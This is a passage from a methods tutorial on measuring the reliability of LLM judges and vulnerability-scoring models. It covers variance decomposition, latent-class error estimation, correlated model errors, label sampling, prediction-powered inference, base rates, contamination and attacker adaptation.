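Five prompts with two runs each do better than any number of runs with one prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, separates errors that reorder the items from errors that shift every score equally. The table covers only the first kind. An equal shift doesn't matter if a reviewer reads the 20 highest-scoring functions, but it can change which functions get read if the reviewer reads everything scoring 7 or more.

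The same limit applies when a language model grades the answers of other models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 such grades. With a single judge, reliability can't exceed

V / (V + F),

where V is the variance that comes from real differences between the models under test, and F is the variance that comes from judges favouring particular models. The number of questions doesn't appear in the formula, so adding questions can't raise the limit. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, the limit was 0.80 with six current judges and 0.60 when the panel also included a weak judge and an outdated one. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised it to 0.99, but an answer then won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it first.

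The largest source of error depends on the task. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts, and differences between the texts accounted for an average of only 34.4% of the variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, where two small models graded answers 50 times each, 44.7% of the variation arose between repeated grades for the same question. Random variation was a serious problem for those two judges, but Messing found that it had almost no effect on the average result on a chatbot safety benchmark. There, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. On a general-knowledge test with an answer key, differences between questions accounted for about 80%.

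In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), Messing recommends a small pilot that varies everything at once, followed by a main test that spends its budget on reducing the largest source of error. For the study's safety benchmark, going from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only about 5% more, at 120 times the original cost.

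### A design that others can repeat

Here is one way to compare two models on the 200 functions.

1. Choose the result and the smallest difference that matters before running anything. The result might be the AUROC between patched functions and others of similar length.
2. Test the software on answers written by hand, including a refusal, an empty answer and "7 out of 10". Then read 20 real answers from each model and compare them with the recorded scores.
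3. Check that repeated runs really are new. When Anand first repeated the grading, 99.8% of the repeats were stored copies of earlier responses, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Different response identifiers would show that the provider generated each answer separately.
4. Run a pilot with 30 functions, three prompts and three runs of each prompt. For two models that takes 540 calls. The prompts should ask for the same judgement on the same scale, because a prompt about severity and one about exploitability measure different things.
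5. Use the pilot to choose the main design. If the prompts disagree more than repeated runs do, add prompts. If the results depend mostly on which functions are in the test, add functions, preferably from a second program.
6. Run the handicapped version through the same procedure.
7. Apply a second reading rule to the stored answers. If the conclusion changes, find out which rule misreads them.

The number of runs depends on the difference that the evaluator wants to detect. If s is the standard deviation of a model's overall result between runs, and d is the smallest difference that matters, then

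runs per model = 2 × (1.96 × s / d)²

makes the margin of error equal to d. With s = 5 points, as in the comparison of Borealis and Gemma 3, a difference of 6 points requires 6 runs and one of 3 points requires 22. About twice as many would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The formula covers only variation between runs. To allow for the choice of functions, the evaluator can repeatedly draw 200 functions at random from the 200, with replacement, and recalculate the difference each time.

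Both models should get the same functions, prompts, score scale and treatment of unreadable answers. The model versions must also stay the same, and the comparison has to start again if a provider replaces one. Identical technical settings can still be unfair. For example, a limit of 100 tokens may suit a model that answers at once but cut off one that reasons first. Each model needs enough tokens to finish its answer, and the evaluator should report any setting that differs.

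Published work often lacks the details needed to repeat a test. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings for each of their eight benchmarks and couldn't reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone. In a sample of 628 papers, Anand found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. A report on the 200 functions should include:

- the claim under test, the smallest difference that matters, and any claims that the result doesn't support, such as an error rate;
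- the functions, how the evaluator chose them, and any exclusions;
- every prompt in full, including general instructions to the model;
- the exact model versions, dates, randomness settings, length limits and stop signals;
- the program or grader that read the answers, with the number of refusals and unreadable answers for each model;
- the number of runs and the spread between them;
- the results for each prompt and each program separately, especially any that reverse the ranking;
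- the results of the handicapped version;
- the models' full answers, so that other people can score them again.

Full answers may describe unpatched flaws. The evaluator can first publish a cryptographic hash of those answers, then release the text once the developers have fixed the code.

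## Estimating error rates from agreement or a few labels

A well-designed comparison can show which of two models ranks the 200 functions better, but not how many urgent functions a team would miss by reading only the flagged ones. One way to estimate that number is to infer several models' error rates from how often they agree, which requires no labels but relies on a strong assumption about their mistakes. Another is to have experts label a small sample and use those labels to correct the model's verdicts on the rest.

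### Three raters and no labels

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the error rates of individual observers when nobody knew the patient's true condition. They applied the method to five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery, according to a review by Walter and Irwig (1988), *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. Statisticians call the true condition a latent class, meaning a category that exists but that nobody observes. The calculation alternates between two steps:

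1. Guess each item's true class, for instance by majority vote, and calculate each rater's error rates as if the guesses were right.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate how probable each class is for each item, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.

The method repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. It assumes that the raters' errors are independent given the true class, so one model missing an urgent function must not make another more likely to miss it.

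A simple case can be solved by hand. Suppose that three models call each function urgent or not urgent, and that model 1 is right with probability a₁ whether or not the function is urgent. Models 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Let d = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Then

2 × agreement₁₂ − 1 = d₁d₂.

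If the observed agreements are 0.74 (models 1 and 2), 0.66 (1 and 3) and 0.62 (2 and 3), then d₁d₂ = 0.48, d₁d₃ = 0.32 and d₂d₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only d₁:

d₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So d₁ = 0.8, d₂ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and d₃ = 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, and the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would fit equally well, so the evaluator also has to assume the models do better than guessing. With only 200 functions, the 95% interval for the first model's accuracy runs from about 79% to 100%.

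Assuming equal error rates for both classes is unrealistic when urgent functions are rare. If three programs each flagged 5% of functions at random, each pair would agree on 90.5% of them, and the formula would give each program an accuracy of 95%, although each would catch only 5% of the urgent functions. The full method avoids this by estimating misses and false alarms separately. With three raters, there are seven unknowns (two error rates each, plus the base rate), and the eight possible patterns of answers supply seven independent frequencies, which leaves none to test whether the errors are independent. Four raters supply 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, so the evaluator can at least test how well the model fits.

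Two raters are enough if they rate two populations with different base rates, as Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. They used two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. Without confirmed diagnoses, they estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The figures match closely, but those patients came from the same sanatorium study. Hui and Walter suggested that it is reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests hardly meet that condition.

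The estimates are much less precise when the condition is rare. In Walter and Irwig's example, three radiologists examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, and the estimated base rate was 5.4%. The first radiologist's estimated miss rate was 23.5%, with a standard error of 11.2 points, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 45%. The 200 functions contain about a ninth as many positive cases.

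### When the raters make the same mistakes

Suppose three models are each 80% accurate, but half of each model's errors fall on the same 10% of functions, where a reassuring comment misleads all three. Their other errors are independent. Each pair then agrees on 82% of functions, and the formula estimates each model's accuracy at 90%.

If only two of the raters share errors, the formula can even rank the raters in the wrong order. Suppose an expert is 90% accurate and two similar models are 80% and 70% accurate. If the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 6% of functions. If both are wrong on 15% instead, they agree on 80%, while their agreement with the expert stays at 74% and 66%. The formula then estimates the expert's accuracy at 75% and the models' at 97% and 82%. Three independent raters with these estimated accuracies would produce the same agreement rates, so the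 evaluator couldn't detect the mistake from those rates alone.

Language models do share errors. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, choose CVSS ratings for over 31,000 CVEs from their descriptions. They report that all six models wrongly rated the effect on availability for the same 28.7% of CVEs. If the errors had been independent, this would have happened for about 0.4%.

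The 28.7% may not be a share of all the CVEs, though. The corresponding figure for attack complexity, 17.9%, is higher than GPT-5's error rate of 15.3%, which is impossible if both are shares of the same total. If the percentages refer to CVEs that at least one model got wrong, all six were still wrong about availability on at least 14% of the whole set. Some of those errors may be in the labels, since a wrong label makes all six models look wrong even if they are correct. Many descriptions also leave out facts that the rating depends on. Using a classifier trained on the labels to combine the six models' outputs raised average accuracy only slightly, from 78.6% for GPT-5 alone to 79.5%.

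Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel of models adds. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% predicted for independent voters. Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors. By design, the test included many sentences on which people disagree, so the loss may be smaller on clearer questions. More accurate models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to make more similar errors.

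The cost of shared errors depends on the individual error rates too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their errors:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models that are each wrong 20% of the time would both be wrong on 4% of items if their errors were independent, and on 8% if the correlation between their errors (ρ) were 0.25. Choosing models from different families gives only limited protection against shared errors. In one comparison, based on the models' internal activations, using different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

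Gorbett and colleagues can prove without labels that two models share some errors. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both statements, both must have made an error. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and this check could prove only 2% to 11%. The rest were mostly consistent mistakes, where a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, and no check of this kind can distinguish those from correct answers.

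*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proved that an LLM judge's pass-or-fail grades can be used to rank other models without labels, given enough data. The judge must pass good answers more often than bad ones, and its error rates must be the same for every model it grades. The models' true pass rates remain unknown. With three or more grade levels, even the ranking may be impossible to determine. For example, if one model gets more "medium" grades than another and fewer "low" and "high" ones, which model is better depends on whether the judge tends to give "medium" to good answers or to poor ones.

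### What 50 or 200 labels can show

Labels remove most of this uncertainty if the evaluator samples properly. Suppose the model flags 1,200 functions, or 12%, in a larger collection of 10,000. The evaluator doesn't know that 933 of the 10,000 are urgent, or that the model has flagged 747 of those and 453 harmless ones. The model's recall is therefore 80%, and its false-alarm rate is 5%.

The simplest design is a random sample, in which every function has the same chance of selection. The table shows typical results, with 95% intervals calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

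| Measure | 50 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47 of 50: 84% to 98% | 187 of 200: 89% to 96% |
| Precision | 4 of 6: 30% to 90% | 15 of 24: 43% to 79% |
| Recall | 4 of 5: 38% to 96% | 15 of 19: 57% to 91% |

The intervals for accuracy offer little reassurance, because a program that flagged nothing would be 91% accurate. Recall matters more to this team, and its interval is wide because only the urgent functions in the sample count towards it. Quadrupling the number of labels roughly halves the width of an interval. In Feng and colleagues' study of bug reports, even 240 labels left a margin of about 6 points either way, almost as large as the best prompted model's 6.7-point lead over a word-frequency program.

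In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the functions into groups and samples each group at its own rate. Suppose experts label 100 of the 1,200 flagged functions and find 62 urgent ones, then label 100 of the 8,800 unflagged functions and find 2. Scaling up gives 1,200 × 0.62 = 744 urgent functions among the flagged ones and 8,800 × 0.02 = 176 among the unflagged ones, so estimated recall is 744 / 920 = 81%. Using the unscaled counts would give 62 / 64 = 97%, which is too high because the experts labelled a smaller share of the unflagged functions.

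This design narrows the interval for precision to 52% to 71%. The interval for recall is still about 55% to 94%, because recall depends on the two missed functions. Moving labels to the unflagged functions and dividing those functions by score helps. Suppose 144 of the 186 missed functions are among the 1,800 that score from 4 to 6. Splitting 150 labels equally between that group and the 7,000 lower-scored functions would reduce the standard error of the number missed from about 103 to 84.

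Labelling only the 1,200 functions that the model scored high enough to flag can't show how many urgent ones it missed, because the labels would be the same whether the rest contained no urgent functions or a thousand. If experts also label a sample of 100 unflagged functions and find none urgent, up to 3% of all the unflagged functions, or 264, could still be urgent.

Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* considers the same problem in medicine, where doctors usually confirm only positive results. A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose experts confirm as urgent 60 functions that two models both flagged, 20 that only the first flagged, and 15 that only the second flagged. The estimated number of urgent functions that both missed is 20 × 15 / 60 = 5. If the models tend to miss the same functions, the true number could be far higher.

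### Correcting a flagged rate

The share of functions that a model flags is a poor estimate of the share that are urgent. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave the correction for medical tests. Flags come from urgent functions that the model catches and from false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

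Sensitivity is another name for recall. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

With 12% flagged, 80% sensitivity and 5% false positives,

true rate = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 9.3%.

When urgent functions are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. The same calculation gives 12.8% with a false-positive rate of 2%, and 5.6% with a rate of 8%. If the model had flagged only 4% of functions, the estimate would be negative, which would suggest chance variation or error rates that don't apply to this code. Error rates measured on one program may not hold for another with a different style or mix of flaws.

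### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a few expert labels with many model verdicts and doesn't require the model's errors to follow any particular pattern. For the 10,000 functions, it works like this:

1. Run the model on everything. It flags 12%.
2. Have experts label a random 200. They call 19 urgent (9.5%), and the model flagged 24 of the same 200 (12%).
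3. Subtract the model's rate in the sample from the experts' rate. The difference is −2.5 percentage points.
4. Add that difference to the model's rate on everything: 12% − 2.5% = 9.5%.

The labels alone also give 9.5%, because this sample happens to contain the same share of flagged functions as the whole collection. If the sample had contained a larger share by chance, the calculation would have adjusted for it.

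This method mainly narrows the interval, reducing the margin of error from 4.1 points with the labels alone to 3.6 points. A later version, PPI++, weights the model's verdicts according to how well they match the labels. A weight of about 0.6 narrows the margin here to about 3 points, which would otherwise take about 355 labels. If the model's verdicts were worthless, the weight would be close to zero and the result would be about the same as using the labels alone.

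The labelled functions must be a random sample of the collection, or the evaluator must reweight them to match it. A correction learned from last year's code could be wrong for this year's.

Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when an LLM judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

### Two newer methods for imperfect judges

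*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge with imperfectly known error rates to test whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. The same test works for the share of urgent functions. An evaluator might want to show that fewer than 12% are urgent. If exactly 12% were urgent, we would expect the model to flag 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 14% of functions. A test that treated the 80% and 5% as exact would accept the claim if the model flagged less than about 13.4%, so the observed flagged rate of 12% would pass.

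But those error rates come from only 19 urgent functions and 181 others. The method allows for this by lowering the limit to

limit = 0.14 − 1.645 × √(0.14 × 0.86 / 10,000 + 0.12² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 19 + 0.88² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 181) ≈ 11.0%.

The observed 12% is above that limit, so the claim fails. A claim of "fewer than 15%" would pass, since its limit is about 13.0%. The three terms under the root come from the model's verdicts, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The first is so small that running the model on a million functions would barely reduce their sum.

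The method assumes that the expert labels are correct, that both sets of functions come from the same source, and that the judge flags bad items more often than good ones. It also relies on a normal approximation, which is rough with 19 urgent functions. In the experiments, versions of prediction-powered inference detected acceptable failure rates more often than this method did. Feng, Shen and colleagues accept the lower detection rate because their method reports the judge's error rates, which helps an evaluator choose a better judge.

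In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. They choose the combination that makes all the observed labels and verdicts most probable, but restrict each error rate to a 75% interval calculated from the expert labels. For a judge that caught 15 of 19 urgent functions, the sensitivity would have to lie between about 65% and 86%. The restriction can introduce some bias, since the true value may fall outside the interval, but it prevents a small sample from producing wild estimates.

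The basic method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't divide the items into groups. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, even the 30% reduction is equivalent to having only about 43% more labels.

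### A judge with the right order and the wrong scale

An LLM judge may rank items much as experts do but give them very different scores. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models resist requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored each conversation from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better resistance. Three experts then scored 50 of the conversations without seeing the judge's scores or the models' names.

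The experts agreed closely with each other (intraclass correlation 0.912, where 1 is perfect). The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.777 with the experts' average (95% interval 0.62 to 0.88). But the judge scored the conversations 23.8 points higher on average, which made the models look much safer than the experts thought they were.

Subtracting 23.8 from every score wouldn't remove the error, because the judge was 17 points too high on the 31 conversations it called safe, 31 on the 11 it called borderline, and 40 on the 8 it called unsafe. After the subtraction, the safe conversations would score about 7 points too low and the unsafe ones about 16 points too high.

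| Claim | If every score is 23.8 too high | If the excess grows as scores fall |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation A is safer than B | Holds | Usually holds |
| A scores 10 points higher than B | Holds | Fails, because the judge understates the gap |
| 80% of conversations score above 70 | Fails | Fails |
| The average score is 82.5 | Subtraction corrects it | Subtraction works only for the same mix of conversations |

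Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. Even the ranking may be unreliable, because a judge can favour one group of models. In a second test, which scored how harmful the models' answers were, GPT-4o-mini scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than the average of five other judges, but answers from other families only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. The average scores of all 12 models lay within 8.6 points of each other, so a bias of five or six points towards GPT models could easily change the ranking.

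The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* recommends a regression that estimates the graders' biases and the models' performance together. People would need to grade some of the same answers as the judge, from each model family, to separate a real difference between families from the judge's bias.

A scale error like the one in FUSE would matter much less for listing the top 20 of the 200 functions than for applying a threshold of 7. Experts could check that threshold by labelling some functions on both sides of it.

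### When the experts disagree

All these corrections assume the expert labels are correct. If two experts disagree on 20% of functions, their average error rate is at least 10%, because at least one of them is wrong each time they disagree, as with verdicts that change after renaming.

Small labelling error rates matter a lot when urgent functions are rare. Suppose an expert labels all 10,000 functions and mislabels 5% of the urgent ones and 5% of the others. The expert would call 886 of the 933 urgent functions urgent, along with 453 of the others, so a third of the "urgent" labels would be wrong. Every method above would then estimate the urgent share at about 13.4% instead of 9.3%. More labels from the same expert would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

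Experts also disagree with themselves. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite a study in which 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again.

Kappa depends on the base rate, as Walter and Irwig point out, so a low kappa doesn't always mean the experts were careless. Two experts who are each right 95% of the time on both urgent and non-urgent functions, with independent errors, would have a kappa of 0.81 if half the functions were urgent, but only 0.45 if 5% were.

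Jin and colleagues treat the experts' agreement with each other as a ceiling on how closely any judge can match them, which is a little too strict. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.50, and differ only because each expert adds separate random errors to the truth, a perfect judge would correlate at 0.71 with either expert and 0.82 with their average. Averaging over more experts would raise the correlation further, but it can't remove a mistake that all the experts make.

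If experts often disagree, the evaluator should first try a narrower question. "Can an outside attacker make this function write past the end of the buffer?" will probably produce better labels than "Is this function urgent?" If experts still disagree, the evaluator can report the model's results against each expert separately, which shows which conclusions change with the choice of expert and so aren't established.

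### When to buy labels

Labels are the better choice when the decision depends on an error rate or a threshold, provided that the share of items experts disagree on is smaller than the margin that matters. An indirect check is better when the decision depends only on a ranking, or when the labels would be too unreliable. Even then, the check is useful only if it could expose a fault that earlier checks would miss. For example, a fourth comparison that a line-counting program would also pass adds very little, and 50 labels would be more useful.

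The evaluator can estimate the cost before deciding. For a margin of m around a proportion p,

labels needed ≈ p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / m)².

To measure a precision of 62% to within 10 points, experts would need to label about 91 flagged functions. At two hours each, this would take one person between four and five weeks. Measuring a recall of 80% to within 10 points requires about 61 urgent functions. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 660 labels, or about 33 weeks of work.

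A team that only needs to choose between two models for deciding which functions to read first could reasonably spend its labelling time on verified patches and other indirect checks instead. If the team plans to leave the unflagged functions unread, it needs to label some of them, even if it can only label enough to show that recall is not disastrously low.

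## How a poor judge can pass every indirect check

Ten of the 200 functions belong to a module that experts call risky, and two of those ten are vulnerable. Two models each give two functions in the module a 9 and the other eight a 5. Model A gives its 9s to the two vulnerable functions, and model B gives them to two harmless ones. Outside the module, the two models' scores are the same.

No comparison between groups can distinguish these models. Both give the module an average of 5.8 and the same histogram, and every AUROC, Mann-Whitney or Kolmogorov-Smirnov result for the module against the rest of the program is identical. There are 45 ways to assign two 9s among ten functions. One gives 9s to both vulnerable functions, 16 give a 9 to only one, and 28 give a 9 to neither, but all 45 get the same result on the known-groups check. Within the module, the AUROC for vulnerable against harmless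 functions is 1 for model A and 0.375 for model B, but calculating it requires knowing which two functions are vulnerable. Renaming variables may not expose model B either, because its scores can be consistently wrong.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this limit. Without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on new unlabelled items can be determined only if the available data and other assumptions already determine how the right answers relate to the inputs. So every method of estimating accuracy without labels depends on some assumption, and can fail where that assumption is false.

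To tell the two models apart, the evaluator needs information about individual functions in the module. This could be a label, a crash that a machine can reproduce, or a prediction that distinguishes some of the ten functions from the others. The models disagree about only four functions, so an expert who labels one of the ten at random has a 40% chance of picking one of those four. It therefore makes sense to start with the disagreements.

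### Nine true alerts and 200 false ones

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 software packages are malicious. A model catches 90% of malicious packages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It raises

0.90 × 10 = 9 true alerts and 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200 false ones,

so its precision is about 4.3%. On a test set with 500 malicious and 500 harmless packages, the same model would raise 450 true alerts and 10 false ones, for a precision of 97.8%.

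The AUROC is 0.94 in both cases (treating the verdicts as scores of 0 and 1) because it doesn't depend on how rare malicious packages are. It also barely changes with the improvement that matters most here. To reach 50% precision, the model would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.09%, which would raise the AUROC only to 0.95.

A small test can't confirm a very low false-alarm rate. If a model raises no false alarms on n harmless packages, the 95% upper confidence limit for its false-alarm rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless packages with no false alarms.

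Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect on programs that look for signs that an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that looked suspicious moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, the test sets that mixed both classes contained 16% to 86% attacks or anomalies, and none varied that share.

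A high AUROC may also hold only for the collection that produced it. Abbasi and colleagues found that one type of detector reached 0.996 when trained and tested on the same benchmark, but did no better than chance when trained on a different benchmark from the one used to test it.

PyPI, the Python package registry, began a trial of malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of the number of false alarms, according to Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) in *One Detector Fits All*. They set their own detector, a conventional machine-learning program, to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and ran it on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. It found 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alerts a day, so slightly more than half of its alerts were right. About one package in 1,000 was malicious, as in the example above.

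*MalGuard* (2025) reports even higher precision. Of 64,348 new PyPI packages, the detector flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. Most of the false alarms were harmless test demos that used suspicious functions. These counts don't show how many of the other 64,204 packages were malicious.

### When the model has read the answers

A check can also be circular. If the model learned from the material that the evaluator uses to test it, its agreement with that material is weak evidence of good judgement.

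| What the model may have read | How it affects the check | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' observations | The model repeats a rule of thumb, and the scores match the experts' prediction | Items where experts say that the rule fails |
| The case used as a test | The model recognises a famous attack | Attacks that became public after the model's release |
| Public scores used as a proxy | The model recalls or imitates the published score | New vulnerabilities, before anyone publishes a score |

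A model can legitimately learn from books that patched functions often need another fix, as human reviewers do, and it may be useful if it applies the rule sensibly. But its scores then provide no independent support for the rule, and a match between the scores and the prediction doesn't show that the model can tell when the rule fails. The reviewer who suggested the prediction made an exception for functions that developers had rewritten from scratch, but a model that only repeats the rule would give those functions high scores too.

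The XZ backdoor is an example of the second problem, because it was public before Udeshi and colleagues tested GPT-5 on it. The third problem also arises in forecasting. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many test questions come from sites where people have already published forecasts. A model that "matches human performance" on these questions may have copied those forecasts. Similarly, a model that matches EPSS may have read EPSS scores.

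### Testing on newer items

One remedy is to use items that didn't exist when the model was trained. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date as the boundary, provided that the developer's instructions to the model haven't changed since. The developer's stated training cutoff isn't safe, because later data can enter through further training or through those instructions.

The evaluator should also turn off web access, because *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that searches restricted to old pages still returned later information, which inflated forecasting results. Asking the model to ignore what it knows isn't enough. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that models' forecasts could still benefit from later facts that the models avoided mentioning.

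*JavaVulBench* (2026) splits its test items for each model into those published before and after the training cutoff, and asks users to report both the overall score and the score on the newer items. If the model does worse on the newer items, it may have memorised some of the older ones, but the newer ones may also be harder. In *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (2026), two conventional code scanners, which can't memorise anything, had much lower recall on recent CVEs, while the two tools based on language models lost only a little.

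Such a scanner is a useful control. Suppose the model's recall falls from 80% on old flaws to 65% on new ones, while the scanner's falls from 60% to 50%. If the new flaws are harder to find and this affects both equally, the added difficulty accounts for 10 of the 15 points the model lost, and memorisation might explain the other five.

Another possible cause is unfamiliarity with the surrounding code. *CVE-Factory* (2026) attributes most of a similar drop to the models knowing the software projects less well. Qwen3-Coder took an average of 10.3 steps to make its first successful edit on newer flaws, compared with 6.4 on older ones. A team using the model on its own private code can expect results closer to those on unfamiliar projects.

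The absence of a drop in scores after a model's training cutoff can mislead too. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of question based on the same scientific papers. On new problems that a language model wrote from the papers' theorems, eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher for papers from after their cutoffs. On questions that blanked out words in the papers' abstracts, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower for the later papers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rewriting the material made it harder for models to recognise. An evaluator who used only the rewritten questions would have found no sign that the models had been trained on the papers.

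Contamination may not explain every good result. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, 2026) found little sign of a memorisation advantage on CVEFixes, a widely used collection of vulnerability fixes. *Trident* (2026) reports that malware-detection rules written with a language model's help worked about as well on nearly 5,000 samples first seen more than a year after the model's cutoff. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) first checked that older and newer Linux kernel flaws were of similar types, then found that AI agents were not significantly better at reproducing those published before the cutoff. But the odds ratios were 1.13 and 1.29 in favour of the older flaws (p = 0.84 and 0.55), so a moderate advantage remains possible.

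*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) also found no measurable benefit from contamination. Its comparison of results before and after the cutoff is weak evidence, because the best detection score was 52.1%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, which left little advantage to lose. Its inspection of the training data is more convincing. For 84% of the test samples whose CVE numbers also appeared in a training set, the vulnerable function was missing from that set or matched to the wrong entry.

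Few evaluators can inspect the training data of a commercial model. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) describes a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, that found no content from the PrimeVul benchmark. This makes it less likely that training data taken from web pages included the benchmark, but the search could not cover companies' private data.

New items also have the least reliable labels, because attackers have had little time to exploit them. A model that has never seen an item can still score it by its length, or pick the wrong pair within a risky module.

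### Attackers change their habits

A pattern that held for past attacks may stop holding once attackers know it is being used to detect them. Suppose 80% of past backdoored packages kept binary files among their tests, compared with 35% of harmless packages. Finding such files has an evidence ratio of 0.80 / 0.35 ≈ 2.3 in favour of a backdoor. If attackers learn about the rule and only 20% of new backdoored packages have such files, the ratio drops to 0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 0.57. The rule now makes backdoored packages look safer than harmless ones, yet it would still pass every test on the old attacks.

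Even accurate labels on old attacks can't fix this. Montaruli and colleagues found that disguising malicious packages usually got them past several existing detectors. Training their own detector on disguised examples made it more robust. In an 80-day trial, it found six more disguised packages than the version trained without such examples, but two fewer undisguised ones.

An attacker can easily change a name or comment, but a backdoor has to do something when it runs, and that behaviour is harder to hide. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes a tool called Lily that runs the old and new versions of a program on many inputs and looks for unusual new behaviour. Lily caught the backdoor in 90% of ten-minute runs on individual code changes and 83% of those on whole releases, with false-alarm rates of 0.2% and 4.3% respectively.

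Those results come from 13 backdoors, only three of which reproduce real attacks. Kokkonis and colleagues also examined how attackers might adapt. They aim to make evasion harder and more likely to attract attention, but don't rule it out. An evaluator could apply the same standard to a language model's score by having a tester who knows the scoring criteria try to lower it without removing the flaw, and recording how much work that takes.

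Language models that grade other systems can themselves be attacked, as Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) show in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 studies.

### Are fixed rules safer than AI judges?

A team might try to avoid manipulation by replacing the AI judge with a fixed rule. Fujiyama and Shamim compared the two in September 2026. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* covers software that attacks a system as a test and then decides whether the attack worked. It examines whether someone who controls the system's responses could make the software confirm a flaw that isn't there.

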